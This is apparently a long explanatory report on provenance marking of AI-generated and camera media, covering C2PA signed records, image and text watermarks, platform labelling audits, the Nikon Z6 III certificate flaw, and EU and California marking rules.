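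A platform can get conflicting answers even from the record alone. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that widely used checking tools disagreed about the same image, including whether AI had generated it. Showing the results separately, as OpenAI's API does with the record and the watermark, at least lets people see the conflict.

### One photograph, four changes

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a town square with a van parked at the left edge. The camera signs the file, and the file's record has the code for digital capture. The image has no watermark. The photographer then makes three changes in software that supports Content Credentials, and a reader makes a fourth.

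Suppose an editing program removes grain from the dark areas of a photograph. The new provenance record refers to the camera's file and has IPTC's code for algorithmically altered media, which lists noise reduction as an example. EU law doesn't require a mark for this edit, and the record doesn't mislead anyone. But some noise-reduction tools use generative models, and IPTC's code for edits with generative AI also covers enhancement. If the program used that code, a platform might put an AI label on an accurate photograph, as Meta did in 2024.

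Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a square, then uses an AI tool to erase a van and fill the gap with invented paving stones. The provenance record describes the picture well, because it contains the code for an edit with generative AI and the coordinates of the filled area. The tool also adds a watermark to the whole image, so a detector correctly finds that an AI tool processed the picture. But a website that used this result to label the picture "AI-generated" would mislead its readers, because nearly everything they see was in the square.

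**Cropping.** The photographer cuts off the left third of the picture, including the filled area. The new record adds the crop and keeps the earlier records, so the history still correctly includes a generative edit even though no invented paving stones remain. Software that reads only the latest record will miss that edit, while software that reads the whole history may label the picture as AI-edited without explaining that the edited part is gone. The watermark covered the whole picture, so a detector may still flag what is left. That result is more misleading than before the crop, because everything still visible came from the camera.

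**Screenshot.** A reader takes a screenshot of the picture on a phone and shares the new file, which has none of the signed records. A phone that signed its screenshots could accurately use IPTC's code for a screen capture, but the code wouldn't describe the picture on the screen. If the watermark survives, it is the only mark left, and it suggests that AI was involved in a picture that now shows only what the camera recorded. If it doesn't, the picture looks like any other unmarked photograph, and a viewer can't learn from the file that it came from a signing camera or that there was a van in the square.

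## Why do marks disappear before content reaches a viewer?

When the travel agency in the earlier example posts its beach picture, the social network's servers normally decode the file into pixels, shrink and compress the picture, and save several new files, perhaps a small one for the feed and a larger one for people who tap on it. Viewers see these new files. The signed record belonged to the original file, and the new ones won't have one unless the network's engineers have arranged for it. A watermark is in the pixels, so it passes into every copy, though compression may weaken it.

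### Ordinary ways to lose a mark

Social media platforms routinely strip metadata on upload, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI. Many other steps also remove it, and a file can lose its metadata before it leaves the generator's website. The technology news site The Decoder found that a video from Sora, OpenAI's now discontinued generator, kept its Content Credential if the user clicked the download button but lost it if the user saved the video through the browser's menu.

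| What happens | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A platform compresses an upload | Lost, unless the platform signs the new file | Usually survives |
| A program converts the file to another format | Lost, unless the program supports Content Credentials | Usually survives |
| A delivery network sends a smaller version to a phone | Lost, unless the network can sign that version | Usually survives |
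| Someone sends a picture in a messaging app | Usually lost, but may survive if they send it as a file attachment | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives, but less reliably if the picture is small on the screen |
| Someone copies text out of a PDF | Lost | Survives, but a detector needs a long enough passage |

A popular picture goes through many of these steps, so the losses compound. If each step preserved the record 80% of the time, about a third of pictures would still have it after five steps (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

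### Why platforms discard metadata

Privacy is a strong reason to delete metadata. A phone photo may contain the exact place and time it was taken, so parents who post a picture of their child in the garden may reveal their address without meaning to. Deleting all the metadata protects them without anyone having to decide which fields are sensitive. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, gives privacy as Facebook's reason and attributes the loss on Twitter, now X, to the system that compresses its images.

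Metadata also takes up space, which gives services a reason to remove it. A 25-kilobyte record sent a billion times adds 25 terabytes of traffic. Much image-processing software is also older than Content Credentials, which companies began developing in 2021. It reads the pixels, changes them and writes a new file without copying the credentials, which didn't exist when the software was written.

A platform could delete the location and keep the statement that AI made the picture, but it can't just copy the old record into the new file. The record contains hashes of the original file, so a checking tool would report that someone had altered the compressed copy. The platform has to check the record before processing the file, then use its own certificate to sign a new record for each copy and include the original in the history. If it makes five sizes of every picture, it needs five new records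 for each upload.

A platform could also store the original record on its servers and let viewers open it from the post. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let people download the complete record or examine it with other tools. This helps people who view the post on the platform, but not those who receive a saved copy.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that signed metadata depends on many different hosts being able to preserve and interpret it. Support on one platform is not enough, because the next website can discard a record that the previous one preserved.

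### How often do platforms label AI content?

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that its Content Credential named OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube added a notice, which viewers had to open the clip's description to see. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One clip per platform is too few to estimate a labelling rate, but the test is good evidence that platforms normally removed these credentials in October 2025.

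Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

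Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The result depended on the tool, the platform and the device Indicator used for the upload. Results may have differed between devices because some apps process a file before sending it.

The most recent test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), took place on 21 September, seven weeks after the EU and California marking rules began to apply. The researchers asked ten generators for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files to four platforms and checked for an automatic label 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

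| Platform | March 2026, tools from three companies | September 2026, ten tools |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The different choice of tools does not seem to explain Instagram's improvement, since in September Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. But five files is a very small sample, and the researchers used a single account. The September figures also seem to include notices that appear only in a post's description, which many viewers would miss.

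Fifteen of the 17 files contained a standard machine-readable mark. The other two, from the company Luma, had only a visible logo. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, so most of the failures happened after the generator had added a mark.

Posts by real users had labels less often. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "war", "police" and "storm", and annotated a sample of the results by hand. They found 43 deep fakes, of which 14 had a platform label. The deep fakes in their full annotated sample, which also included results from searches for AI-related words, had a median of 160,000 views.

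This 33% rate is lower than the 61% in the upload test, perhaps because some of the generators never added a mark, the files had passed through other apps, or someone had deliberately removed the mark. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also counted only content with clear visual signs of AI, so it may have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

### Lost, unread or not shown

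A post can lack a label because the mark was gone before the platform checked the file. The mark may also have arrived intact, but the platform's software didn't look for it or couldn't interpret it. Or the software may have read the mark, but the platform didn't show a label. An outside tester sees the same unlabelled post in all three cases.

A platform can read a provenance record, use it to decide whether to label a post, and then discard it, so a missing record in the downloaded post doesn't show that the platform never read it. YouTube probably did this in The Washington Post's test. YouTube described the clip as synthetic, but the posted copy no longer had its Content Credential.

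IPTC examined Indicator's March results and found that platforms missed some marks because they were looking for different signals. Meta's generator stated in an ordinary metadata field that AI had made the picture. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google put the same statement inside a C2PA record, each using a different version of the standard. LinkedIn recognised the records from both companies, while Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's, which had a simpler structure. IPTC recommends that generators put the statement in both places.

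There were similar gaps in September. X labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but none from the other six tools. Two of those six, Adobe and CapCut, produced files with Content Credentials that passed a public checking tool, so X evidently doesn't label every file that has them. TikTok says it uses C2PA metadata to detect AI content, but it didn't label either of OpenAI's files, which both had that metadata. YouTube didn't label OpenAI's video, though it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March.

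When a platform doesn't read a mark, viewers need a detector to check for themselves. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS found that seven of 13 companies with popular generators had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. At the time, existing systems had until December to comply with EU law, but California's rules already applied.

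A platform may read a mark without showing viewers a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally. Platforms may also put the label where few people look. Among the labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, all the labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The other labels appeared only in the post's description.

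Each failure needs a different fix. A platform that loses records has to change its image processing, while one that doesn't recognise them needs better reading software. A platform that already reads the mark only has to change what it displays, which should be the easiest fix.

In May 2026, YouTube began using its own detection system, which can label content whose marks are gone. Creators can remove labels that rest on this system alone, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This lets creators correct wrong labels, but people who want to deceive viewers can also remove accurate ones.

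### How well do watermarks survive?

In the Google tests described earlier, Gowal and colleagues detected SynthID more than 99% of the time after a single ordinary change. *SpecGuard* (2025), a paper on a rival research watermark, reports that software read about 99% of the watermark's bits correctly after people shared the images on platforms such as X and Instagram.

These are developers' tests of their own methods, and *AI Watermarking* points out that it is unclear how closely published watermarks match the ones companies use. The September audit is more direct evidence. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they had uploaded and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, but that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' marks. Those tools look for both SynthID and metadata, so they probably detected the watermark. However,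 only four of the 17 files had a SynthID watermark, and the researchers couldn't download every type of post.

TikTok was the only platform that consistently included its own AI labels in downloaded files, as metadata and as a C2PA record. So someone who saves a labelled video from TikTok and posts it elsewhere may pass on a new signed record, even if the generator's original record is gone.

A hidden mark can remain after someone removes the visible watermark. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave Google's Gemini chatbot five pictures from Google's image generator with the visible watermark removed. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated.

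Text watermarks survive copying, but the rewording that Anthropic warns about can destroy them even when nobody is trying to hide the source, such as when a newspaper translates a press release.

Deliberate removal is a much harder problem. Young and colleagues cite recent research that removed invisible watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly, with little loss of quality. They compared signed metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and two combinations of these, and rated none of them as resistant to removal attacks. They expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three methods.

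Publishing a watermarking system can make it easier to attack. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to its inner workings. Young and colleagues warn that even a public detector can help attackers, and recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys. Their warning conflicts with the EU and California requirements to give the public access to detection tools.

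Marks are therefore more useful for tracing content from people who make no effort to hide its source than for catching skilled deceivers.

### Recovering a lost record

Software can use the identifier in a watermark to find a picture's signed record again after the two have been separated. The record's signature is still valid, but its hashes won't match a compressed copy of the picture. The link between record and picture then depends on the watermark, and the hashes can't show whether someone made other changes to the picture after it lost its record.

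The look-up service must keep the certificates and time stamp with each record so that software can check the signature later. Storing a small copy of the original would also let a person compare it with the picture in question. Young and colleagues leave open whether one central service should hold the records or many companies should each run their own.

A provider can also use a fingerprint to find the record when no watermark is left, but the fingerprint database must cover the provider's entire output. At 8 bytes each, fingerprints of ten billion pictures would take only 80 gigabytes. Adding a 10-kilobyte thumbnail of each picture, so that a person could check the matches, would take 100 terabytes. Video needs far more fingerprints, because a one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames.

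#### Wrong matches

The risk of a wrong match increases with the size of the database. Suppose the chance that an unrelated picture matches any particular stored fingerprint is one in a billion. A search through ten billion fingerprints would then return ten wrong matches on average. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but it would also miss more cropped or compressed pictures.

Partly edited photographs cause another kind of wrong match. The service needs fingerprints that stay the same after small changes, so the portrait with the tree removed by an AI tool may have nearly the same fingerprint as the original. A search for the original could return the edited version's record and suggest that AI had altered a genuine photograph. The thumbnail would help only if the reviewer noticed the missing tree.

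Watermark identifiers don't have this problem, because the original portrait never had the watermark, although copied watermarks remain a risk. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only records that a tool has validated, whether those records were in the file or found through a watermark. They would reserve fingerprint matches for investigators who can examine each one by hand.

Privacy rules can also limit recovery. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories that choose to log or fingerprint outputs must let users control what is stored and for how long, and must delete logged outputs once they no longer need them. If a company deletes the only copy of a picture's record after a year, a watermark found later can still identify the generator, but the details in the record are lost.

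### What the Code promises about existing marks

The Code also covers marks already in a file when someone gives it to an AI system. Suppose the travel agency uploads its beach picture to another company's AI editor, which adds a sunset. If that company has signed the Code, it must make "best efforts" to preserve the existing metadata and must not intentionally remove or alter it.

This promise has several limits:

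- It covers metadata but not watermarks, so the editor may weaken or overwrite the first company's watermark.
- It applies only where preserving the metadata is technically feasible and the metadata follows an open standard that the software can recognise.
- The company may change or replace metadata to keep it accurate after an edit, or for purposes such as security audits and research.
- The company isn't responsible for other companies' marks, or for what its customers do afterwards.

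The Code acknowledges that signatories can't guarantee that customers will obey terms of use that ban removing metadata. For free and open-source systems, a note in the documentation can replace the ban.

The Code only encourages signatories to preserve marks on platforms and search engines they also run. It defines "encouraged" measures as voluntary, so Google's signature as a provider doesn't commit YouTube to keeping the records in uploaded videos. From January, California's rule will require large platforms to keep such records where technically feasible.

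## How widely is C2PA used, and what holds it back?

California's rule on preserving records can help only if someone signed the file, and most pictures that people want to check have no signed record. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026) reports on 31,734 checks made between 16 September and 1 November 2026 with a free image checker run by Uravation, a Japanese AI training and consulting company. Only 5.8% of the images had a C2PA record, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing.

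People choose which images to submit, and many had probably passed through a social network that removed the metadata. The 5.8% is therefore a fair guide to what a doubtful viewer will find, but a poor guide to how many generators and cameras sign their files.

Provenance records, when present, helped identify AI use that was often unclear from appearance alone. Uravation's tool also scores how artificial an image looks. Only 39.9% of the images whose records showed generative AI scored 70 or more, the level the tool treats as a high likelihood of AI.

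### The 2025 audit of 50 generators

The widest audit of marking among generators is still the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who found machine-readable marks in 38% of 50 image systems. They wanted the most used systems but had no usage figures, so they took the top search results. They searched Google for "AI image generation" and picked ten companies that ran their own models and let Europeans try them free. The same search supplied 15 more systems from Google and 15 from Apple's App Store. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models: the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the page, and five apps listed as trending.

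A system passed the test for machine-readable marking if the researchers detected a mark or the provider reported one in its documentation. The test for visible labels was stricter because the system had to put the label on the saved deep fake automatically, without leaving the choice to the user.

| Kind of system | Number | Machine-readable mark | C2PA record | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
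| Companies running their own models | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Apps that name the outside model they use | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Apps that do not name their model | 15 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

C2PA had reached 10% of the systems. Nineteen systems (38%) had watermarks, but five of those marked only some of their images. Without those five, the share is 28%. Visible labels appeared automatically in only 8% of systems.

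The audit may have missed some marks. The researchers could detect only techniques they knew about, and a few apps had no download button, so they had to save those pictures another way, which may have removed the metadata.

### What has changed since August 2026

In the upload test of 21 September described earlier, nine of the ten generators put a standard machine-readable mark in their files. The test covered tools such as Gemini, Grok and Adobe's, and eight of the ten comparable systems already had a mark in 2025. The overall figure that year was 38% because only 11 of the other 40 systems had one. The newer test did not include those 40, so its result can't be compared with the 38%.

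Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* has the same limit. For their August census, Indicator and WITNESS chose companies that, by estimates of web traffic, passed California's threshold of one million monthly users. The 13 included the voice company ElevenLabs, the music generator Suno, and HeyGen and Synthesia, which make talking avatars. Some providers had publicly committed to watermarking only after the EU and California rules began to apply, which suggests the laws led companies to act when voluntary schemes had not.

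Detection tools have become more widely available since that census. On 7 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, having previously limited it to groups such as journalists and researchers (林, 2026, *Google、AI生成物の判定ツールを一般公開*). The tool also covers services from OpenAI and Nvidia. EBU Spotlight (2026), a site of the European Broadcasting Union, counts Meta and TikTok among the companies that introduced detectors in recent months. Suno's songs now come with a C2PA record, which the Japanese journalist 松尾 (2026) examined in *Sunoで作った曲に付く「AI生成証明書」を開けて試してみた*.

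Companies that join C2PA do not necessarily add Content Credentials to what their AI systems generate. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to add them to images and videos from its meta.ai service.

### Cameras, editing software and newsrooms

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Leica built a dedicated chip into the camera, while most other makers add the feature through firmware, the camera's internal software. Sony requires photographers to buy a licence for the feature, according to the photography magazine The Phoblographer.

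In May 2026, Canon began offering a system to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). It works with two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Canon issues the certificates, applies the time stamps and provides the tools for checking a picture's history. Nikon launched a signing service in August 2025 and had to suspend it within weeks. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone is on C2PA's list of conforming products.

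Adobe includes Content Credentials in its Creative Cloud programs. Support also matters in the software that organisations use to store and search their pictures, because a signed photograph may stay there for years before anyone publishes it. Fotoware, a Norwegian company that sells such software to museums and other institutions, added C2PA support in September 2026, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026).

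News organisations are interested in C2PA but mostly still testing it. The agency AFP ran a trial during the 2024 US presidential election and is now working with the software company Dalet to build C2PA into the encoding and distribution of news video. A working prototype is due in the first quarter of 2027 (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携*). Japanese broadcasters cannot send C2PA records over the air, as 小寺 (2026) reported in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* after an industry summit in Tokyo, so viewers at home would see the footage without them.

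小寺 also argues that the purpose of C2PA is reversing. Supporters first promoted it as a way to expose fakes, but now that generated video can look real, its main use may be to let broadcasters prove that their own footage is authentic. The summit's example was Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces AI disinformation in wartime.

### Where viewers can see a record

Fewer companies show credentials than create them. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* described browsers and platforms as still adding verification. According to *AI Watermarking*, Google has said it will use C2PA metadata to indicate which images in its search results are AI-generated. On social networks, the label depends on the platform, the tool and the device. Where no label appears, a viewer usually has to save the file and upload it to a checking website, such as C2PA's Verify or Adobe's Inspect.

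There is also no agreement on what a viewer should see. C2PA is introducing security levels for signing certificates, so that a key in protected hardware can be rated higher than one in ordinary software. But Young and colleagues noted in February that no guidance yet explained how those levels should affect the display, and that every platform might choose differently. Without such guidance, a strongly protected record and a weakly protected one may look the same on screen.

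### Who may sign

The C2PA Trust List contains the certificate authorities that verification software should accept. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, describes a second list for time-stamping authorities in its guide *Trust lists*. DigiCert was one of the first authorities on the main list (DigiCert, 2025).

These authorities may issue full signing certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by the certificate company SSL.com. A newspaper therefore needs a conforming product, such as a camera or a publishing system, and cannot get a certificate just by proving that it is a newspaper. The product's maker submits it to be evaluated for conformance and security. Once accepted, the product appears on a public list, and the maker can ask a listed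 authority for a certificate. According to C2PA, the authority may also ask for live evidence, such as proof from the device's hardware that it is in a secure state.

The programme opened in June 2025. Before that, the Verify website used a temporary list to determine which signers to treat as known. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Certificates issued under it keep working until they expire, and C2PA promises that content signed while they were valid will always count as valid under the old rules.

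That promise has failed in at least one case. Arizona's Secretary of State, whose office runs the state's elections, signed images in a pilot scheme. One image passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later in both Verify and Inspect, although nobody had changed the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* attributes such failures partly to expired certificates and notes that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

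The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the C2PA conformance programme with the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code or how the product behaves. Nemecek and colleagues note that Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require independent audits of marks either.

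### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Eight days after the release, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture.

Horshack first got his camera to sign a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then did the same with a generated image of a pug flying an airliner. He converted the image to Nikon's raw file format and inserted the data into a raw file from a second Z6 III, which had no certificate. He then used the multiple-exposure mode on the certified camera, which signed the image as a photograph. He got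 a genuine signature on a false claim without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key.

Nikon suspended the service, but this stopped only new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud, which deleted the certificate. Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, honest photographers' as well as Horshack's. Time stamps could not have kept the credentials on genuine pictures valid, because the flaw had existed from the start.

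Revoking a certificate has an effect only if the verification software checks for revocation. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed verification. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used open-source checker, to change its default.

To protect privacy, C2PA's specification makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The only method it permits is to ask a server run on behalf of the issuer about that particular certificate, which may reveal that someone is examining a file signed with it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that published lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would be more private because a checker could download the whole list without revealing which certificate it was checking.

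In April 2026, the researchers checked an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed, using two conforming tools. Adobe's Inspect still reported the signature as valid, Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), the signing service was still switched off in August 2026, a year after its launch.

### Objections and replies

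#### A signature does not make a picture true

A camera that signs its images will produce a valid record even of a staged scene. *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) made this case to broadcasters in August, arguing that the technology improves accountability but cannot determine what people should believe.

Defenders can reply that C2PA was never meant to judge truth, and the World Privacy Forum, a research group critical of the standard, accepts this in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. A reviewer can still use a record to find out whom to ask. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a conflict between a signed history and a watermark gives the reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. It also argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge the claims.

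This is a good answer for a picture editor with time to read the whole record. It is less convincing for someone glancing at a badge on a phone, especially since promotional material and public statements have sometimes overstated what the standard can do, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. The Nikon case is also worse than the objection assumes, because even the statement about which device took the picture was false.

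#### Small makers bear the cost

A two-person app company must pass the same conformance process as Adobe to get a trusted signature. Rijsbosch and colleagues warned that marking duties might fall disproportionately on small app and website developers, even though a handful of companies supply most of the models. They suggested moving the work to those suppliers, for instance by treating a company that sells ready-to-use access to its model as the provider under EU law.

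That would work better for watermarks than for signed records, because an app that resizes the supplier's picture still needs its own certificate to sign the new version. Free signing code reduces the expense, and an app could build in another company's conforming product. Photographers may have to pay for a Sony licence or a new camera, and many will have no client who asks for signed pictures.

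#### Records can expose the people who make them

Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, retold an example from a report by WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her international distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. Information from her setup might identify her, even though she never used AI.

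C2PA allows signers to redact some sensitive data and asks developers to make the system opt-in. The World Privacy Forum says that products could override these protections. C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech. The filmmaker's case shows how this might happen without bad intent, since she would lose the distribution deal if she opted out. The EU's Code of Practice is more careful. According to IPTC, it asks signatories to leave privacy-sensitive details out of optional extra metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user requests them.

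Privacy protections can also weaken security, as researchers showed by changing the location in a signed Pixel photograph. They propose recording redactions with additional signatures, so that a photographer could remove the location but nobody could make up a new one.

#### Few people sign, and few people check

At Uravation's rate, someone who checks 17 pictures will find a C2PA record in about one of them. Most people would soon stop checking, which gives photographers little reason to pay for a signature that few people check. Partial adoption also hurts people who don't use C2PA. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in a picture, so a photographer with a ten-year-old camera may unfairly come under suspicion.

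AI providers that signed the EU Code now have to add signed metadata whether or not anyone reads it. Ordinary cameras have no comparable obligation until California's device rules begin in 2028. Until then, most new records may identify AI content rather than authenticate real photographs. An AFP executive has proposed going beyond the law by watermarking all content, whether or not AI made it.

News agencies also don't have to wait for the public. AFP's video project aims to deliver verifiable footage to broadcasters, which are few enough to agree among themselves on how to sign and check files. For music, the incentive may be money. On 4 December, YouTube announced that it would exclude fully AI-generated songs from its music subscription revenue, as 松尾 reported. Such a rule gives a platform a financial reason to read the provenance record in a Suno song, but also gives the uploader one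 to delete it.

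## Which companies can add the mark, and why do they hesitate?

Anyone who handles a text can damage its watermark, but only the company running the language model can add one like Claude's. Suppose a software company sells local newspapers a tool that drafts articles from reporters' notes. The tool sends each request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

The software on the cloud servers has to apply the watermark, because the watermark takes effect as that software picks each word. The software company receives finished sentences and can't add the watermark to them, but it can easily lose it. With Sonnet 4.6, changing the temperature from its default may be enough. The watermark will also largely disappear if the company has a second, cheaper model rewrite the drafts, because that model then chooses the words.

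| Company | Text watermark | Signed record in a file | Duty under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Designs it | Adds it to files made with its own tools | Marking and detection for its own apps |
| Cloud partner (Amazon) | Has to apply it when serving the model | Depends on the service | Probably none for this tool |
| Software company | Can't add it, but can weaken it | Has to sign the PDFs that its tool exports | Marking and detection |
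| Newspaper | Weakens it by editing | Can lose it when converting the file | A label on some articles |

An AI-generated article about council spending informs the public on a matter of public interest, so the newspaper has to label it unless someone reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility. The Code of Practice encourages toolmakers to offer a button that adds the label.

### Who is responsible for the mark?

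Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. The European Commission only encourages model developers to build marking into their models, mainly to help the businesses that use them. For the most powerful general-purpose models, marking may also be one of the measures that developers must take against systemic risks. Anthropic is responsible for marking in the Claude app, but the software company is responsible for it in the newspaper tool, even though it has much less control over the watermark.

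The software company may rely on Anthropic's watermark if it meets the Act's requirements, but the company must be able to demonstrate this to a regulator. The same applies to Anthropic's detector. Signatories of the Code may reuse a supplier's documentation and test results, which would save a small company most of the work.

Companies have little to reuse so far. Nemecek and colleagues found in September that no provider had published how it calibrates its text detector. Anthropic promises technical guidance, but tells businesses that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires. These businesses can apply for access to Anthropic's detector to check their own output.

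With that access, the software company could generate articles at its usual length and settings, count how many the detector flags, and do the same with articles that people wrote. If the detector flags none of 300 human articles, the company can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 with none flagged.

A company that builds on Google's Gemini has a harder task, because it would have to take the presence of the watermark largely on trust. Google stated in a reply on its developer forum that there was no public or self-service tool for checking text from its hosted models. Its public SynthID Detector covers images, video and audio, and a text version of its cloud detection service had no release date.

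Coverage can also depend on how a customer reaches the model. Until 10 November, when Anthropic expected to finish its rollout on Amazon Bedrock, a business might get marked text from Opus 4.7 by calling Anthropic directly and unmarked text by calling it through Bedrock. Signed records still depend on the route because they need Claude's own file-generation features. Microsoft Foundry and a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, offer these features. If the newspaper tool uses its own software to turn Claude's text into a PDF, the software company has to sign the file.

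### Europe only, or everywhere?

Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". It hasn't explained the difficulty. One probable cause is that the company can see where a request comes from but not where the text will go. For example, a business in Ohio may call Claude and send the answer to a customer in Lyon.

Raschka asked why Anthropic didn't mark text only for EU users, since the watermark needs no retraining. Someone replied that Anthropic offers Claude on the EU market and that its output may end up there. The Act's wording gives this answer some support, because it requires providers to mark "the outputs" of a system, with no exception for users elsewhere. The Commission's guidelines protect foreign providers from duties that arise only from incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU, but this protection covers only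 systems that nobody has offered there.

Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) reports that OpenAI watermarks text for eligible users in the European Union and lets API customers anywhere opt in. This spares users in other countries a watermark that their laws may not require. But a translator in Serbia can send unmarked ChatGPT text to a client in Germany, and a business that uses the API and has European customers has to know that it must switch the watermark on.

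### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model also controls the software that picks the words. Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, and a widely used open-source library includes it, so users can apply the watermark with little more than a configuration setting and can omit it just as easily. Users can also remove the watermark from an image model if it is added in a separate step after generation, by deleting that step.

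Developers can't recall the copies of a model that people already have. A company can replace the files in its online repository with a marked version, but the old files remain on private computers and other websites. The December deadline had no effect on those files, which will keep producing unmarked output for as long as people run them.

Under EU law, releasing a complete AI system, such as an image app, under an open-source licence doesn't exempt the provider from marking. But according to the Commission's guidelines, someone who publishes only a model under such a licence has no marking duty. Whoever turns the model into a system under their own name has that duty, whether they are a start-up with an image app or a city council that runs a chatbot on its own servers.

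Even careful operators will find it hard to make their marks useful to others. Google's open-source detector for SynthID-Text works only for someone who runs the model and manages the keys. If 50 companies run the same model with SynthID-Text, each with its own key, a reader who wants to check a letter would need 50 detectors and have to know that all 50 companies exist.

Signed metadata has a similar problem with keys. If a program signs files on the user's own computer, the signing key must be there too, and a skilled user can copy it and sign anything. The European Commission's Code therefore waives the requirement to keep the key confidential where this isn't possible, and gives local use as an example. A record signed with such a key satisfies the Code but is weak evidence of where a file came from.

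#### Training the mark into the model

Researchers have tried to avoid the separate step by putting the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. For images, the developer can fine-tune the decoder, as in the Stable Signature method described earlier. For text, one approach is to train a second model to imitate a large amount of text written by a watermarked model. The second model learns to prefer the words that the key favours, and it does so even when ordinary software does the sampling. Such models can produce text that a detector easily identifies. One detector then covers every copy, and users don't have to switch anything on.

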